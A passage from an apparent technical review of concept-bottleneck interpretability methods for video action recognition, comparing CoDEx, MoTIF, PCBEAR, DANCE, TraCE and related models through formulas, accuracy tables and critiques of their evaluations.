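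When the predictor comes before the temporal module m, the model scores a concept like "open door" in every window. This gives a time course such as 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1, and the model has to predict the class "opening a door" from this and other time courses. An explanation can therefore include which concepts were present and when. It leaves out how the encoder recognised an open door, and it leaves out movement within a single window unless the bank has a concept for that movement. If m mixes the concepts freely, we can read its inputs but can't trace the class back to single concepts.

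If the predictor comes after the temporal module, a concept can describe a whole event, such as "someone opens the door", with one score for the clip. If h is linear, each concept's share of the class score is easy to compute. But the explanation no longer includes times, and the unexplained part of the network computes the event score from the frames, so any motion would have to be detected there. A hand near a door in a single frame could also produce a high score, and the explanation would look the same.

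When the concept predictor is placed beside the decision, the class is computed directly from the motion features and the concept scores are a second output, as in the network with separate branches that Koh and colleagues considered. These scores show what information the motion features carry, but the class doesn't depend on them. The same is true of a concept predictor fitted to a finished network. The advantage of this design is that an incomplete concept bank doesn't reduce accuracy. In a hybrid design, h receives both z and u. The decision then depends partly on the concepts, and one has to measure how much.

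### CoDEx: concepts from written explanations

A predictor placed after the temporal module needs concepts that describe events. In *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification*, Jeyakumar, Cheng and colleagues (2022) obtained such concepts by asking people why a video has its label. They call their method CoDEx, for "concept discovery and extraction".

They collected the answers for two datasets. MLB-V2E has 2,000 twelve-second clips of baseball in five classes: strike, ball, foul, out and in play. Over 450 crowd workers took a screening test, and the 150 who knew enough about baseball wrote the explanations. MSR-V2E has 2,020 clips of 10 to 30 seconds in ten broad categories, such as cooking, news and animals, with labels and explanations from about 200 people.

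CoDEx turns these texts into concept labels in six steps:

1. Cleaning discards the explanations of corrupted or unlabelled clips.
2. Extraction splits each sentence into its grammatical parts and keeps phrases built around a subject, such as "the batter did not swing".
3. Completion searches every explanation for every phrase, because the parser sometimes misses a phrase in one sentence that it found in another.
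4. Grouping merges phrases that mean the same, such as "the batter did not swing" and "the hitter didn't swing".
5. Pruning keeps a small set of groups that together are informative about the class.
6. Vectorization gives each clip a list of ones and zeros, depending on which of the remaining concepts its explanation contains.

Grouping can't rely on wording alone. "The ball passed inside the strike zone" and "the ball passed outside the strike zone" differ by one word but lead to opposite calls. Jeyakumar and colleagues therefore add a second term to the distance between two phrases:

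d = d_text + λ d_label

The first term compares the wording. The second compares the classes in which the phrases occur:

d_label = p(n_i) p(n_j) / p(n_i + n_j)

Here n_i counts how often phrase i occurs with each class, and p(n) is the probability of such observations, averaged over all possible class distributions. The ratio is large when two separate distributions explain the counts better than a shared one. Suppose there are two classes, all distributions are equally likely, and each phrase occurs five times. If both phrases always occur with "strike", the ratio is 0.31. If one always occurs with "strike" and the other with "ball", it is 77. (CoDEx approximates p, so its own values would differ.)

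CoDEx prunes concepts using mutual information, which measures how much the concepts reduce uncertainty about the class. It starts with the most informative concept, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most new information, until the set has 90% of the information in all the groups. For baseball, grouping reduced 1,885 phrases to 225 groups, and pruning reduced those to 78 concepts. For MSR-V2E, pruning left 62 concepts.

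The writers knew the labels, and grouping and pruning both use them too. The resulting concepts are therefore the reasons people give for a label, and some nearly define it, as "the ball was outside the strike zone" does for "ball". This makes the explanations easy to follow. But the zeros are less reliable than the ones, because a zero means only that nobody mentioned the concept. Someone explaining a foul, for example, may not mention that the batter swung.

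The classifier is close to the design from the previous section. An image network turns each of the 360 frames of a baseball clip into 2,048 numbers, and temporal convolutions combine them, which worked much better than a recurrent network. A layer with one output per concept follows. Next, an attention module gives each concept an importance weight, and a small network computes the class. All the layers above the image features learn together from a joint loss, with the risk of leakage that this brings. In the loss, β sets how much the concepts count:

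L = L_class + β L_concept

The explanation for a clip lists the three most important concepts with their attention weights. A large weight shows that a concept counts for a lot in the input to the last layers, but not which class it favours, because those layers are nonlinear. Jeyakumar and colleagues call them a black box. When they replaced these layers with a linear classifier, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on baseball and 1.7 on MSR-V2E. That seems a small loss in exchange for concept contributions that can be added up.

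The bottleneck itself did not measurably reduce accuracy. On baseball, the best version got 68.4% with no bottleneck, 68.2% with one, and 68.4% with a bottleneck and attention. On MSR-V2E, the figures were 61.7%, 61.4% and 61.7%. These differences mean little because accuracy varied by more than a point between training runs.

A network given only the concepts from the written explanations did better than any of these, with 75.7% and 65.2%. Jeyakumar and colleagues conclude that better concept prediction would improve the classifier. They are probably right, but some of the lead may come from the writers' knowledge of the label, which isn't available to a model classifying the video.

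Their tests of the six steps also show that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the concepts. Without pruning, accuracy on baseball stayed at 68.4%, but the AUC of the concept predictions (the probability that a clip with the concept scores higher than a clip without it) dropped from 0.88 to 0.77. Part of the drop may come from rarer concepts that pruning would have removed. With single words in place of phrases, accuracy fell to 63.5% and AUC to 0.73.

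In a survey, crowd workers chose the best of four explanations for a clip's label. They chose the attention model's concepts 68% of the time for baseball and 57% of the time for MSR-V2E. Two of the three alternatives, single words and a random selection of common concepts, were weak. The workers also judged how well the phrases fit the label, which they could do without knowing how the model had arrived at it.

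CoDEx doesn't show when each concept occurs, because the predictor comes after the temporal module. Its output could contain "the batter hit the ball" and "it was caught by the fielder" without showing which came first. Jeyakumar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some phrases imply a sequence by themselves, such as a batter hitting the ball on the ground.

*TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same placement but is easier to interpret. A frozen video encoder summarises the whole clip, one layer predicts the concepts, and a sparse linear classifier computes the class from them. The concepts are objects, scenes and recurring paths of movement. The concept layer learns first and stays fixed while the classifier learns, so training the classifier can't change the concept scores. On action recognition, TraCE scored an average of 1.0 point below comparable models without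 concepts. Its explanations still cover the clip as a whole.

### Concept scores as a sequence

Not knowing when each concept occurs is a serious gap for long videos. The cooking videos in the YouCook2 dataset last about five minutes, and a recipe is a series of steps. In *Drop the Details, Get the Gist*, Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima (2026) put the concept predictor before the temporal module. They cut each video into six-second windows, one starting every three seconds, and scored every window against thousands of phrases such as "mince ginger". An ordinary transformer then predicted the recipe from the sequence of scores. With the best settings, it was right for 89.5% of the videos, against 90.7% for a black-box baseline. On household activities from ActivityNet, the figures were 93.5% and 94.3%. When the transformer received the scores of all concepts, its accuracy on YouCook2 was only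 72 to 75%.

The scores show what the encoder found in each window, but the transformer makes it hard to see how they lead to the class. Its first step compresses between 8,000 and 10,500 scores into 512 numbers, each a mixture of all the concepts. After that, no number in the model belongs to a particular concept. Yoshiyama and colleagues therefore measure importance from outside, by setting the score of concept i to zero in every window and recording how much the probability of the correct class drops:

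q_i = p(y | S) − p(y | S without concept i)

As they point out, masking one concept at a time misses interactions between concepts. If the classifier can use either "bacon" or "fry bacon", both may get an importance near zero, even though the prediction would fail if both were masked.

### From a video to concept scores in MoTIF

*Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) introduced MoTIF, the "Moving Temporal Interpretable Framework", which keeps the concepts separate inside the temporal module.

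MoTIF first cuts the video into windows, usually of 16 frames. It uses 8 frames for HMDB51, whose clips are short, and 32 for Breakfast, where an average video has about 65 windows. A frozen encoder turns each window into a vector. Image encoders such as CLIP take only one picture, so a randomly chosen frame represents the whole window, and even a concept like "pour" is scored from a still. The Perception Encoder, which its developers adapted to video, summarises eight frames (four for HMDB51). Movement within a window can therefore affect the predicted class only if the encoder takes several frames. Slower changes can also affect it through the sequence of concept scores.

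Knab and colleagues built the concept bank with Qwen 3, a vision-language model (a network that generates text about pictures or video). They gave it windows from training videos together with the class name, had it list objects and actions, then merged the lists and removed near-duplicates. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, they report using up to five videos per class. The bank has 186 to 366 concepts for Breakfast and 1,748 to 2,325 for Something-Something V2, depending on the encoder and the training data. The vision-language model is used only to build the bank and never processes test videos.

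Because the model is given the class, it can put the class name or a paraphrase into the bank. "This is pouring because the concept 'pour' is present" doesn't explain much. Knab and colleagues checked how often this happens with two CLIP encoders. The top concept closely resembled the name of the predicted class in 47% and 59% of explanations on HMDB51, and in 11% and 28% on Breakfast. They then removed every concept that resembled any class name and retrained the models with the Perception Encoder. MoTIF still beat a model that averages over time by 12.8 points on Breakfast, 4.0 on HMDB51 and 3.2 on Something-Something V2, but was 0.6 points behind on UCF101. So most of MoTIF's advantage in accuracy doesn't depend on such concepts, even though they rank first in many of its explanations on HMDB51.

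To score a concept, MoTIF compares the vector v_t of window t with the text vector e_c of concept c:

X_(t,c) = (v_t · e_c) / (|v_t| |e_c|)

Each window's score for a concept is the cosine of the angle between the window's vector and the concept's text vector. This works because the encoders learned to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. A text vector can therefore serve as a concept vector without example clips or hand-labeled concepts. The scores for the whole video form a table with one row per window and one column per concept.

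### One attention map per concept

In an ordinary transformer, attention operates on mixtures of all the columns. MoTIF gives each concept its own attention over time, with three learned numbers, θ_Q, θ_K and θ_V:

A_c(t,u) = softmax over u of (θ_Q X_(t,c) · θ_K X_(u,c))

X′_(t,c) = Σ_u A_c(t,u) θ_V X_(u,c)

The softmax turns the products into positive weights that add up to one. The new score of a concept in window t is therefore a weighted average of that concept's scores across the video, multiplied by θ_V. The weights show which windows the model used. The normalisation step at the end of the block involves all the concepts, but its effect is small. When Knab and colleagues changed one concept's input, the other concepts' outputs changed, on average, by 0.14% of the change in that concept's own output.

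Suppose "open door" scores 0, 0.5 and 1 in three windows, and all three θ are 1. The formula gives new scores of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66. The door is shut in the first window, but the concept now scores 0.50 there because of the later windows. A concept listed for a window may therefore get its score from other parts of the video. Knab and colleagues advise reading the attention maps together with the concept's presence in the window and its contribution to the class. In a video of someone making a sandwich, for example, the map for "bagel" shows that many windows drew on the same few windows.

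MoTIF's attention, like other forms of attention, needs a position code to distinguish opening from closing, and MoTIF adds one to the concept scores before the attention step. The model seems to make limited use of this code on the real datasets, since shuffling the windows lowered accuracy by at most about three points.

Separate maps also take more memory. Training on Breakfast with one of the CLIP encoders needed 10.6 gigabytes, against 0.7 for ordinary attention.

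A variant, MoTIF-ST, first lets the concepts within each window influence one another. It scales that influence by 0.1 so that each score still depends mostly on its own concept. The coupling between concepts rises to 6.8%.

### What one contribution is worth

After the attention step, MoTIF rescales each concept's score and passes it through the Softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which makes it positive. Call the result Z_(t,c). The class score in window t is a weighted sum over the concepts:

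s_t = Σ_c W_c Z_(t,c) + b

For every dataset except Something-Something V2, the weights W_c can't be negative, so a concept can only add evidence for a class. The score for the whole video comes from log-sum-exp pooling, a soft version of taking the highest window score:

S = τ ln Σ_t exp(s_t / τ)

Knab and colleagues set τ to 1. A smaller τ would bring the result closer to the maximum. The same exponentials give each window a weight:

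π_t = exp(s_t / τ) / Σ_u exp(s_u / τ)

The contribution of concept c in window t is W_c Z_(t,c), and its contribution to the whole video is the weighted average Σ_t π_t W_c Z_(t,c).

In a made-up example, a clip has three windows and two concepts, and b = 0. For the class "tennis swing", "racket" has a weight of 1 and "arm swing" has a weight of 2. In the second window, "arm swing" has Z = 1.5, so it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3.

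| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of "racket" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution of "arm swing" | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Class score s_t | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Window weight π_t | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 |

Over the whole clip, "racket" contributes 1 and "arm swing" contributes 2.57, mostly from the second window. For a real HMDB51 clip of the class "shoot bow", Knab and colleagues report contributions of 5.211 for "bow" and 1.680 and 1.586 for the next two concepts.

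The two contributions in the tennis clip add up to 3.57, but the pooled class score is ln(e² + e⁴ + e²) = 4.24. The remaining 0.67 is not attributed to any concept. It is τ times the entropy of the window weights, which measures how evenly the evidence is spread over time. If all T windows have the same score s, the pooled score is s + τ ln T. In a Breakfast video with 65 windows, the entropy term can add as much as 4.2 points. A class that scores 2 in every window then gets 6.2 and beats a class that scores 5 in one window and 0 in the rest, which gets 5.4. A list of concept contributions would not show why the first class won, because the spread of the evidence decided the outcome.

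Softplus causes a smaller problem of the same kind. Its value at 0 is 0.69, so a concept whose rescaled score is 0 still contributes 0.69 times its weight. Training can reduce this contribution by shifting the score down before the Softplus, and a penalty on large activations encourages that shift.

The breakdown by concept and window is most useful when the model is wrong. In a film clip from HMDB51, a pirate eats an apple and then throws it away. The correct label is "throw", but MoTIF predicted "eat". The concept "eat" contributed most, and its attention was concentrated on the early windows, where the apple is clearly visible. Unlike CoDEx, this breakdown lets someone checking the model see which part of the clip led to the error.

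### Accuracy, and what the comparisons measure

Knab and colleagues tested whether the time courses help by training a time-averaged concept bottleneck, which uses the same encoder and concept bank as MoTIF but averages over the windows before classifying. The table gives the percentage of test videos each model classified correctly. ViT-L/14 is a CLIP image encoder, and PE-G/14 is the largest Perception Encoder they tried. The last three rows show black-box video networks. TSM uses the temporal shift described earlier, and VideoMAE V2 is a large transformer trained on video.

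| Model | Encoder | Breakfast | HMDB51 | UCF101 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-averaged bottleneck | ViT-L/14 | 57.0 | 71.0 | 93.4 | 22.0 |
| MoTIF | ViT-L/14 | 71.0 | 76.1 | 94.8 | 25.8 |
| Time-averaged bottleneck | PE-G/14 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 |
| MoTIF | PE-G/14 | 87.5 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 40.4 |
| MoTIF-ST | PE-G/14 | 87.3 | 82.1 | 98.4 | 41.9 |
| TSM | its own | 59.1 | 73.5 | 95.9 | 61.7 |
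| No frame left behind | its own | 62.0 | 73.4 | 96.4 | 62.7 |
| VideoMAE V2 | its own | – | 88.1 | 99.6 | 76.8 |

The fairest comparison is between MoTIF and the time-averaged model with the same encoder. With PE-G/14, MoTIF gains 11.7 points on Breakfast, 6.8 on Something-Something V2, 5.2 on HMDB51 and 0.5 on UCF101. The Breakfast figures vary a lot between the four data splits because some test sets are harder. But in the split-by-split results that Knab and colleagues give for a smaller Perception Encoder and another concept bank, MoTIF is ahead on all four, by 6 to 16 points. Breakfast probably benefits most because its videos are long and have several stages, and averaging over 65 windows can dilute a concept that appears in only three. Even on Breakfast, the gain need not come from motion or order, since a model that picks out the few windows with strong evidence would also beat an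 average.

Comparisons across encoders are much harder to interpret. On Breakfast, the time-averaged model with PE-G/14 (75.8%) beats MoTIF with ViT-L/14 (71.0%), so the better encoder raised accuracy more than the temporal module did. MoTIF's ranking against DANCE, the concept model from *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, also depends on the encoder. DANCE scored 70.7% on 100 classes derived from HAA500, while MoTIF scored 61.3% with a small CLIP encoder and 89.9% with PE-G/14.

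It also affects MoTIF's lead over TSM on Breakfast. TSM dates from 2019, while the Perception Encoder is from 2025 and was trained on large collections of images, videos and text. So the 28-point difference doesn't show that concepts beat a black box. Testing that would require comparing MoTIF with a black-box temporal module that uses the same frozen PE-G/14 features. Knab and colleagues present the black-box results as context, not as strict baselines.

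On Something-Something V2, MoTIF is 36 points behind VideoMAE V2. Here too the encoders differ, and so does the training, because MoTIF keeps its encoder fixed. To test how much this matters, Knab and colleagues adapted a smaller Perception Encoder, PE-L/14, to the dataset with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. MoTIF rose from 37.3% to 44.8% and the time-averaged model from 31.3% to 39.5%. The adapted time-averaged model overtook the original MoTIF, but MoTIF's advantage with equal encoders shrank only slightly, from 6.0 to 5.3 points. Adapting the encoder may make the explanations less reliable. If the adapter learns from class labels, it can move a window's vector closer to "pour" because that helps the classification, even if nobody is pouring.

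A frozen encoder can't be the whole reason for the gap, because Orlova and colleagues also used a frozen image encoder and reached 55.9% on the same dataset. Their small readout had the full features of every frame, whereas MoTIF has one vector per window, reduces it to similarities with phrases, and processes each phrase separately. When Knab and colleagues let the attention mix concepts, accuracy on this dataset rose by up to 10 points, so keeping them separate accounts for part of the gap.

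The choice of concepts matters about as much as the temporal module. With PE-L/14 and a bank of 284 concepts that GPT-5 wrote without seeing the videos, MoTIF reached 30.0% on Something-Something V2, compared with 37.3% for the much larger bank from Qwen 3. Knab and colleagues also tried separate lists of verbs and nouns. Verbs gave 24.4% and nouns 18.0%, which they took as a sign that a dataset about movement needs action concepts. But the verb list had 135 entries and the noun list only 60. A list of 104 phrases that combine the two, such as "open the box", gave 22.1%, and a list of 391 concepts gave 29.8%. Across these lists, accuracy mostly rises with the number of concepts.

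A longer list may help because it names more of what happens. It may also help because more similarities preserve more of the window's vector, whatever the phrases mean. A fairer test would use lists of equal length. Knab and colleagues come closer to such a test with the Qwen 3 bank, where action concepts alone gave 36.4% and object concepts alone gave 33.8%, but they don't report how many concepts of each kind there were.

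## Can a movement be a concept without being put into words?

The concept banks of CoDEx and MoTIF consist of phrases, which can describe movements poorly. "Arm swing" fits a forehand, a golf stroke and a hook punch. Describing the bend of the elbow and the order in which the hips and shoulders turn could distinguish them. Few readers could picture the movement from such a description, though they would recognise it at once on film. Some recent classifiers therefore show their motion concepts as unnamed moving stick figures.

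### Recognising a movement without describing it

In their 2025 NeurIPS paper on DANCE, the concept model mentioned above, Lee and colleagues argue that a movement can be a concept without being put into words. An explanation is useful only if its reader can tell what each concept refers to. A word is enough for objects and scenes, since most people picture much the same thing when they read "tennis court". But knowledge of movements is largely tacit, meaning people use it without being able to describe it, so an explanation should show the movement. Showing only the joints seems to be enough, because psychologists have long known that people can recognise an action from a few points of light moving where the joints would be.

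The argument holds better for some movements than others. "Bowing" and "standing up" are clear enough, and Lee and colleagues themselves write "lifting" and "lowering" when they discuss the movements in a bench press. A picture can also be ambiguous in a way that a phrase is not. A stick figure swinging its arm has a certain speed, stance and hand height, and the viewer can't tell from the picture which of these the concept requires. A stick figure also lacks the text vector that MoTIF's phrases have, so its predictor has to learn from labelled examples.

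### PCBEAR: postures and short movements

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PCBEAR*, got such labels without having anyone annotate videos. They ran a pose estimator, a network that locates 17 points on the body, on every frame. Each point has two coordinates, so a pose is a list of 34 numbers. They slid a window of T frames along each video. With T = 1, the window contains a single posture, such as a handstand, which they call a static pose concept. With a larger T, it contains a movement, such as the path of a fist during a punch, which they call a dynamic pose concept.

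A clustering algorithm groups windows with similar coordinates, and each group becomes a concept. The group's medoid, its most central member, illustrates the concept for people. Somebody in the dataset performed that posture or movement, whereas an average of many poses might be physically impossible. A video contains a concept if any of its windows belongs to that group.

A frozen VideoMAE encoder turns 16 ordinary frames into a feature vector. A linear layer learns to predict the concept labels from this vector, and a linear classifier computes the class from those predictions. None of these components takes poses as input, so the pose estimator is not needed after training.

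The table gives the percentage of test videos that each version classified correctly. KTH-5 is KTH without jogging, Penn Action has 2,326 videos of 15 actions, and HAA-49 is a selection of 49 classes from HAA500. The three rows marked "small bank" all use 30 concepts for KTH-5, 80 for Penn Action and 300 for HAA-49.

| Concepts | KTH-5 | Penn Action | HAA-49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 95.3 | 79.6 |
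| Phrases, small bank | 96.0 | 97.5 | 77.6 |
| Static poses, small bank | 95.3 | 97.7 | 81.1 |
| Dynamic poses, small bank | 96.1 | 97.3 | 78.7 |
| Static poses, large bank | 96.9 | 97.8 | 82.7 |
| Dynamic poses, large bank | 96.5 | 97.9 | 83.9 |

With equal numbers of concepts, static poses did better than dynamic ones on two of the three datasets, although Lee and colleagues conclude that dynamic concepts work better. With the large banks, dynamic poses did better on Penn Action and HAA-49, but by only 0.1 points on Penn Action. Twelve of the 49 classes in HAA-49 are yoga poses, and others include the plank and the handstand, so a single posture should often be enough to identify the class. The large dynamic bank for HAA-49 has 2,145 concepts for a feature vector of only 768 numbers, so, as with MoTIF's longer lists, we can infer little about the concepts themselves from high accuracy.

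### DANCE, step by step

In DANCE, the same researchers kept the dynamic poses and added concepts for objects and scenes. They build and train the model in seven steps:

1. **Key clips.** A detector finds frames where the pixel values change a lot, and DANCE cuts a short clip of fixed length around each. The aim is to catch distinctive moments, such as the wind-up and the release of a baseball pitch.
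2. **Poses.** A pose estimator turns each key clip into a sequence of 2D joint positions. DANCE discards a sequence if the estimator was unsure of the joints or if they jump implausibly between frames.
3. **Clusters.** The clustering algorithm groups the sequences from all training videos. Each group is one motion concept.
4. **Motion labels.** A video gets a 1 for every group that contains at least one of its key clips, and a 0 for the others.
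5. **Objects and scenes.** The language model GPT-4o receives the name of each class and lists objects and places that usually go with it. A vision-language encoder then scores every training video against every phrase, and these scores serve as labels.
6. **Concept layers.** A frozen VideoMAE encoder computes one feature vector x for the video. Three linear layers learn to predict the three kinds of labels from it.
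7. **Classifier.** With the concept layers fixed, a linear classifier learns to compute the class from all the concept scores.

Steps 6 and 7 amount to

z_motion = W_m x,  z_object = W_o x,  z_scene = W_s x

class scores = W_A [z_motion; z_object; z_scene]

where the brackets join the three lists of scores into one. While W_A learns, a penalty on the absolute size of its weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, so each class depends on a short list of concepts. An explanation shows the concepts that contribute most, with the motion concepts drawn as stick figures. For a bench press, the top three were two arm movements and the object "bench".

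The same weights can show how the model distinguishes similar classes. In DANCE, basketball shots and volleyball sets share several motion concepts but differ in a few finer movements and the object "volleyball poles".

The order of the poses within a key clip matters, because the clustering compares the sequences frame by frame, but the order of the key clips does not. A video whose three key clips belong to groups 4, 9 and 4, in that order, gets the same labels as one whose key clips belong to groups 9, 4 and 9. DANCE can thus have one concept for the wind-up and another for the release, but no label records which came first. As in CoDEx, the explanation also gives no times.

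### Accuracy with and without the concepts

All the models in the next table use the same VideoMAE encoder. HAA-100 is a 100-class subset of HAA500. The model in the second row has the same object and scene concepts as DANCE, but its motion concepts are phrases from GPT-4o.

| Model | KTH | Penn Action | HAA-100 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 89.7 | 97.8 | 73.5 | 88.4 |
| Phrases for motion | 89.9 | 97.7 | 65.3 | 83.7 |
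| DANCE | 91.1 | 98.1 | 70.7 | 87.5 |

DANCE scores 1.4 points higher than the model without concepts on KTH, but 2.8 points lower on HAA-100 and 0.9 lower on UCF101. The gain on KTH may not be real. In the TraCE study, Lee and colleagues trained DANCE five times with different random seeds and got 91.3% on KTH, against 91.1% without concepts, a difference well within the variation between runs. The loss on UCF101 remained, at 89.0% against 89.8%.

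The comparison with phrases is more relevant to the argument for showing movements. Replacing phrases with poses raised accuracy by 5.4 points on HAA-100, 3.8 on UCF101, and about a point or less on the other two datasets. But the pose labels come from measured joint positions, while the phrase labels come from an encoder that matches videos with text. Some of the gain may therefore come from more accurate labels, which would help the classifier whether or not people find the phrases hard to understand.

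### What viewers made of the pose concepts

Lee and colleagues tested the argument in two studies with human participants. In the first, each participant saw a video with two explanations, one from DANCE, and chose the one that better helped them understand the model's prediction. The other explanation came from a concept model using phrases from GPT-4o, a concept model using UCF101's expert-defined attributes, or VTCD, which highlights regions of the video. Participants chose DANCE more than 70% of the time in all three comparisons.

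In the second study, participants rated how well a concept matched the movement in a video, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers chose a concept at random and showed it next to six clips in which it was the most active concept. Pose concepts scored 4.3 on average, expert attributes 3.4 and generated phrases 2.3. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of participants in either study, so the precision of these averages is unclear.

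The ratings support the claim that stick figures convey movements well, but not the stronger claim that words can't. The experts' words scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-4o's, and better words might further narrow the gap with stick figures. The six clips also show each concept at its clearest, and participants couldn't tell what the score depended on. If all six clips show push-ups, a stick figure doing push-ups will match them even when the score depends on the gym floor.

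The result also depends on the videos. For the TraCE study, Lee and colleagues asked 50 people nearly the same question, with four clips per concept, but these clips included two people interacting and hands moving objects. Pose concepts scored 2.5, barely above the 2.2 for phrases from a newer language model, while the paths of movement that TraCE uses scored 4.2. The two studies differ in too many details for an exact comparison, and in each the researchers' newest method scored highest. Still, the drop in the pose concepts' score from 4.3 to 2.5 is what we would expect if a stick figure explains a squat well and a moving cup badly.

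### Backward playback and edited weights

To check that DANCE is sensitive to motion, Lee and colleagues played a video backwards. The model correctly classified the original as a full-body bow. It classified the reversed video as a "burpee", an exercise in which one drops to the floor and gets up. The top motion concepts for the reversed video showed a body standing up. Lee and colleagues report a similar case for PCBEAR, in which the model classified a reversed "clean and jerk", where an athlete lifts a barbell overhead, as a squat.

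Reversing a video changes only the order of its frames, so these predictions can't depend on static cues alone. But each case is a single video, and a score that depends on both frame order and the surroundings could change in the same way.

Because DANCE's classifier is linear, a person can also edit it. One video of a cricket shot was misclassified as "table tennis shot", and the scene concept "table tennis club" had contributed heavily to that prediction. Setting the concept to zero corrected the answer. Lee and colleagues then tried edits that apply to a whole class, using UCF-101-SCUBA, a version of UCF101 with altered backgrounds in the test videos. For volleyball spiking, they found a relevant motion concept that was active but had a weight of zero for the class. Changing the weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and caused one new one, raising accuracy from 84.0% to 86.5%. With further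 edits for golf and tennis swings, they report a rise from 77.7% to 82.0%. The two gains are not directly comparable because their starting points differ.

The researchers chose which weights to set to zero by examining how the model handled videos with altered backgrounds. They describe no separate set of videos for this in the main text, so they seem to have used the same videos to choose the edits and to score them. If so, the gains show that a person can fix errors they have already seen, but probably overstate the benefit on new videos. A fairer test would be to choose the concepts and weights using half of the altered videos, measure accuracy on the other half, and check that accuracy on the original videos doesn't fall.

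### Are the motion scores only about motion?

Lee and colleagues describe DANCE's concepts as disentangled, meaning that motion is separate from objects and scenes. Each of the three has its own concept list, labels and weights (W_m, W_o and W_s). The motion labels are also free of appearance because they come from joint positions, which contain no clothes or backgrounds.

However, all three layers receive the same vector x, which describes everything the encoder found in the video. Training rewards W_m for predicting the pose labels by any means. If most of the training videos with a certain arm swing show a tennis court, the layer can mix arm and court, just as a concept activation vector can. As an invented example, suppose that it learns

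z_swing = 2 × (arm movement) + 1 × (tennis court)

where each term in brackets is 1 if present and 0 if not. The scores are then:

| | Tennis court | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Arm swings | 3 | 2 |
| Arm is still | 1 | 0 |

In a video of a swing on a court, a third of the score comes from the court, but the explanation would show the whole score as a moving stick figure. The user would take this as evidence that the score came from motion, and would find the static cue harder to notice than in a heat map, which might highlight the court.

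The training data make such shortcuts likely. In the PCBEAR study, Lee and colleagues measured how much information their pose clusters on Penn Action shared with the action classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 328 clusters, the score was 50.8. A cluster is therefore often a good clue to the action, and other clues to the action, such as a barbell or a bowling lane, can help predict the cluster.

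DANCE's accuracy on another dataset raises the same suspicion. Chiral SSv2 is part of Something-Something V2, and its classes come in pairs with opposite directions, such as pulling something from left to right or from right to left. A model that used only the objects and the scene would have to guess between the two, getting about half of the videos right. In the TraCE study, DANCE got 81.7%. Its pose concepts may have supplied the direction where an arm was in view. But many of these videos show little more than hands, so some concept scores may have carried information about direction that the concepts don't express.

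The results with altered backgrounds give DANCE some support. The motion concept for volleyball spiking stayed active after the background changed, so it can't have depended on the original background alone. But the player and the ball were still in the picture, and either could have contributed to the activation.

An experiment could settle the matter by filling in the table above with measured scores. Researchers could animate the same recorded joint movements with different bodies, clothes and settings, and then put different movements into each setting. The pose estimator would supply the correct concept label for every video. If the motion scores are separate from appearance, they should change when the movement changes and stay nearly constant when only the appearance does. The difference between the rows would measure the effect of movement, and the difference between the columns the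 effect of appearance. A simpler test repeats one frame for the length of the clip, which keeps the appearance but removes the movement. The score for "arm swing" should then fall sharply. However, frozen clips are unlike anything in the training data, so the encoder may respond to them oddly.

Lee and colleagues ran related tests on TraCE, whose concept scores also come from a single feature vector. In one, the test videos contained only kinds of objects absent from the training videos, and classification using the motion concepts alone was still 94.4% accurate. In another, they assigned each motion concept a direction based on the paths in its cluster. Removing the concepts that matched a video's true direction lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 56.9%, while accuracy was 82.2% after removing an equal number with the opposite direction. These results suggest that TraCE's scores track direction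 and don't depend on familiar objects. Researchers could run the same tests on pose concepts.

One could also guarantee the separation by computing the motion scores directly from the joint positions, without using x. The scores could then depend on appearance only through errors of the pose estimator. However, the classifier would need a pose estimator for every new video, which PCBEAR was designed to avoid, and would fail where the estimator fails.

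### What a stick figure leaves out

Even a perfectly separated pose concept captures only part of the movement in a video. The 17 points end at the wrists and ankles, so they barely distinguish twisting a bottle cap from holding the bottle. They also give positions in the image rather than in three-dimensional space, so the same swing has different coordinates from the front and from the side, and the clustering may treat it as two concepts. It may also separate a slow swing from a fast one.

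DANCE discards pose sequences with hidden joints when it builds its concept bank. But the finished model computes motion scores for every video, even those that show no body, so an explanation for a clip of two hands and a cup can show a full stick figure.

Objects have no pose, so DANCE has no motion concepts for them. If someone knocks over a glass, DANCE can show the reaching arm and list "glass" among the objects, but it has no concept for the spill. If the glass tips over by itself, none of its motion concepts applies. In the TraCE study, Lee and colleagues found that 7.6% of the support for DANCE's ten strongest concepts fell on the object that a hand was moving in Chiral SSv2, compared with 63.5% for TraCE. DANCE's accuracy on this dataset was 4.9 points below that of the same encoder without concepts, while TraCE lost 1.7 points.

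TraCE also shows its motion concepts without naming them, but it builds them from optical flow instead of joints. It follows individual points through a short clip, keeps the 5% of foreground points that move the most, and clusters their paths. This can capture a rolling ball or spilling water as easily as an arm. However, each path records only how far and in which direction a point moves from frame to frame, not where it is in the picture. The paths therefore can't distinguish two people walking towards each other from two people walking apart, since in both cases one path leads left and the other right.

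## What do concept methods find inside trained video networks?

MoTIF, DANCE and TraCE have their concepts built in. To explain any other video network through concepts, researchers have to search the features it already computes. Since 2023, they have tried four main ways to do this: comparing moving and still examples of a concept, clustering pieces of video, clustering the network's own features, and learning a large dictionary of feature directions. Evidence for a motion concept has to separate the movement from the object that moves.

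### Moving rackets and still rackets

Saha and colleagues' method, Video-TCAV, extends concept activation vectors to video and uses two versions of each concept. The still version of "tennis racket" is a cropped picture of a racket, repeated to fill a clip. The moving version is a series of crops that follow one racket from frame to frame.

To make the clips, Saha and colleagues ran an object detector on Kinetics videos labelled "playing tennis" and checked the crops of players, rackets and balls by hand. The size of a crop changes as the object moves, so they set the frame size of each moving clip to that of its largest crop and centred the smaller crops on padding. They made 25 to 30 clips per concept and tested them on three layers of Video Swin, a transformer trained on Kinetics-400.

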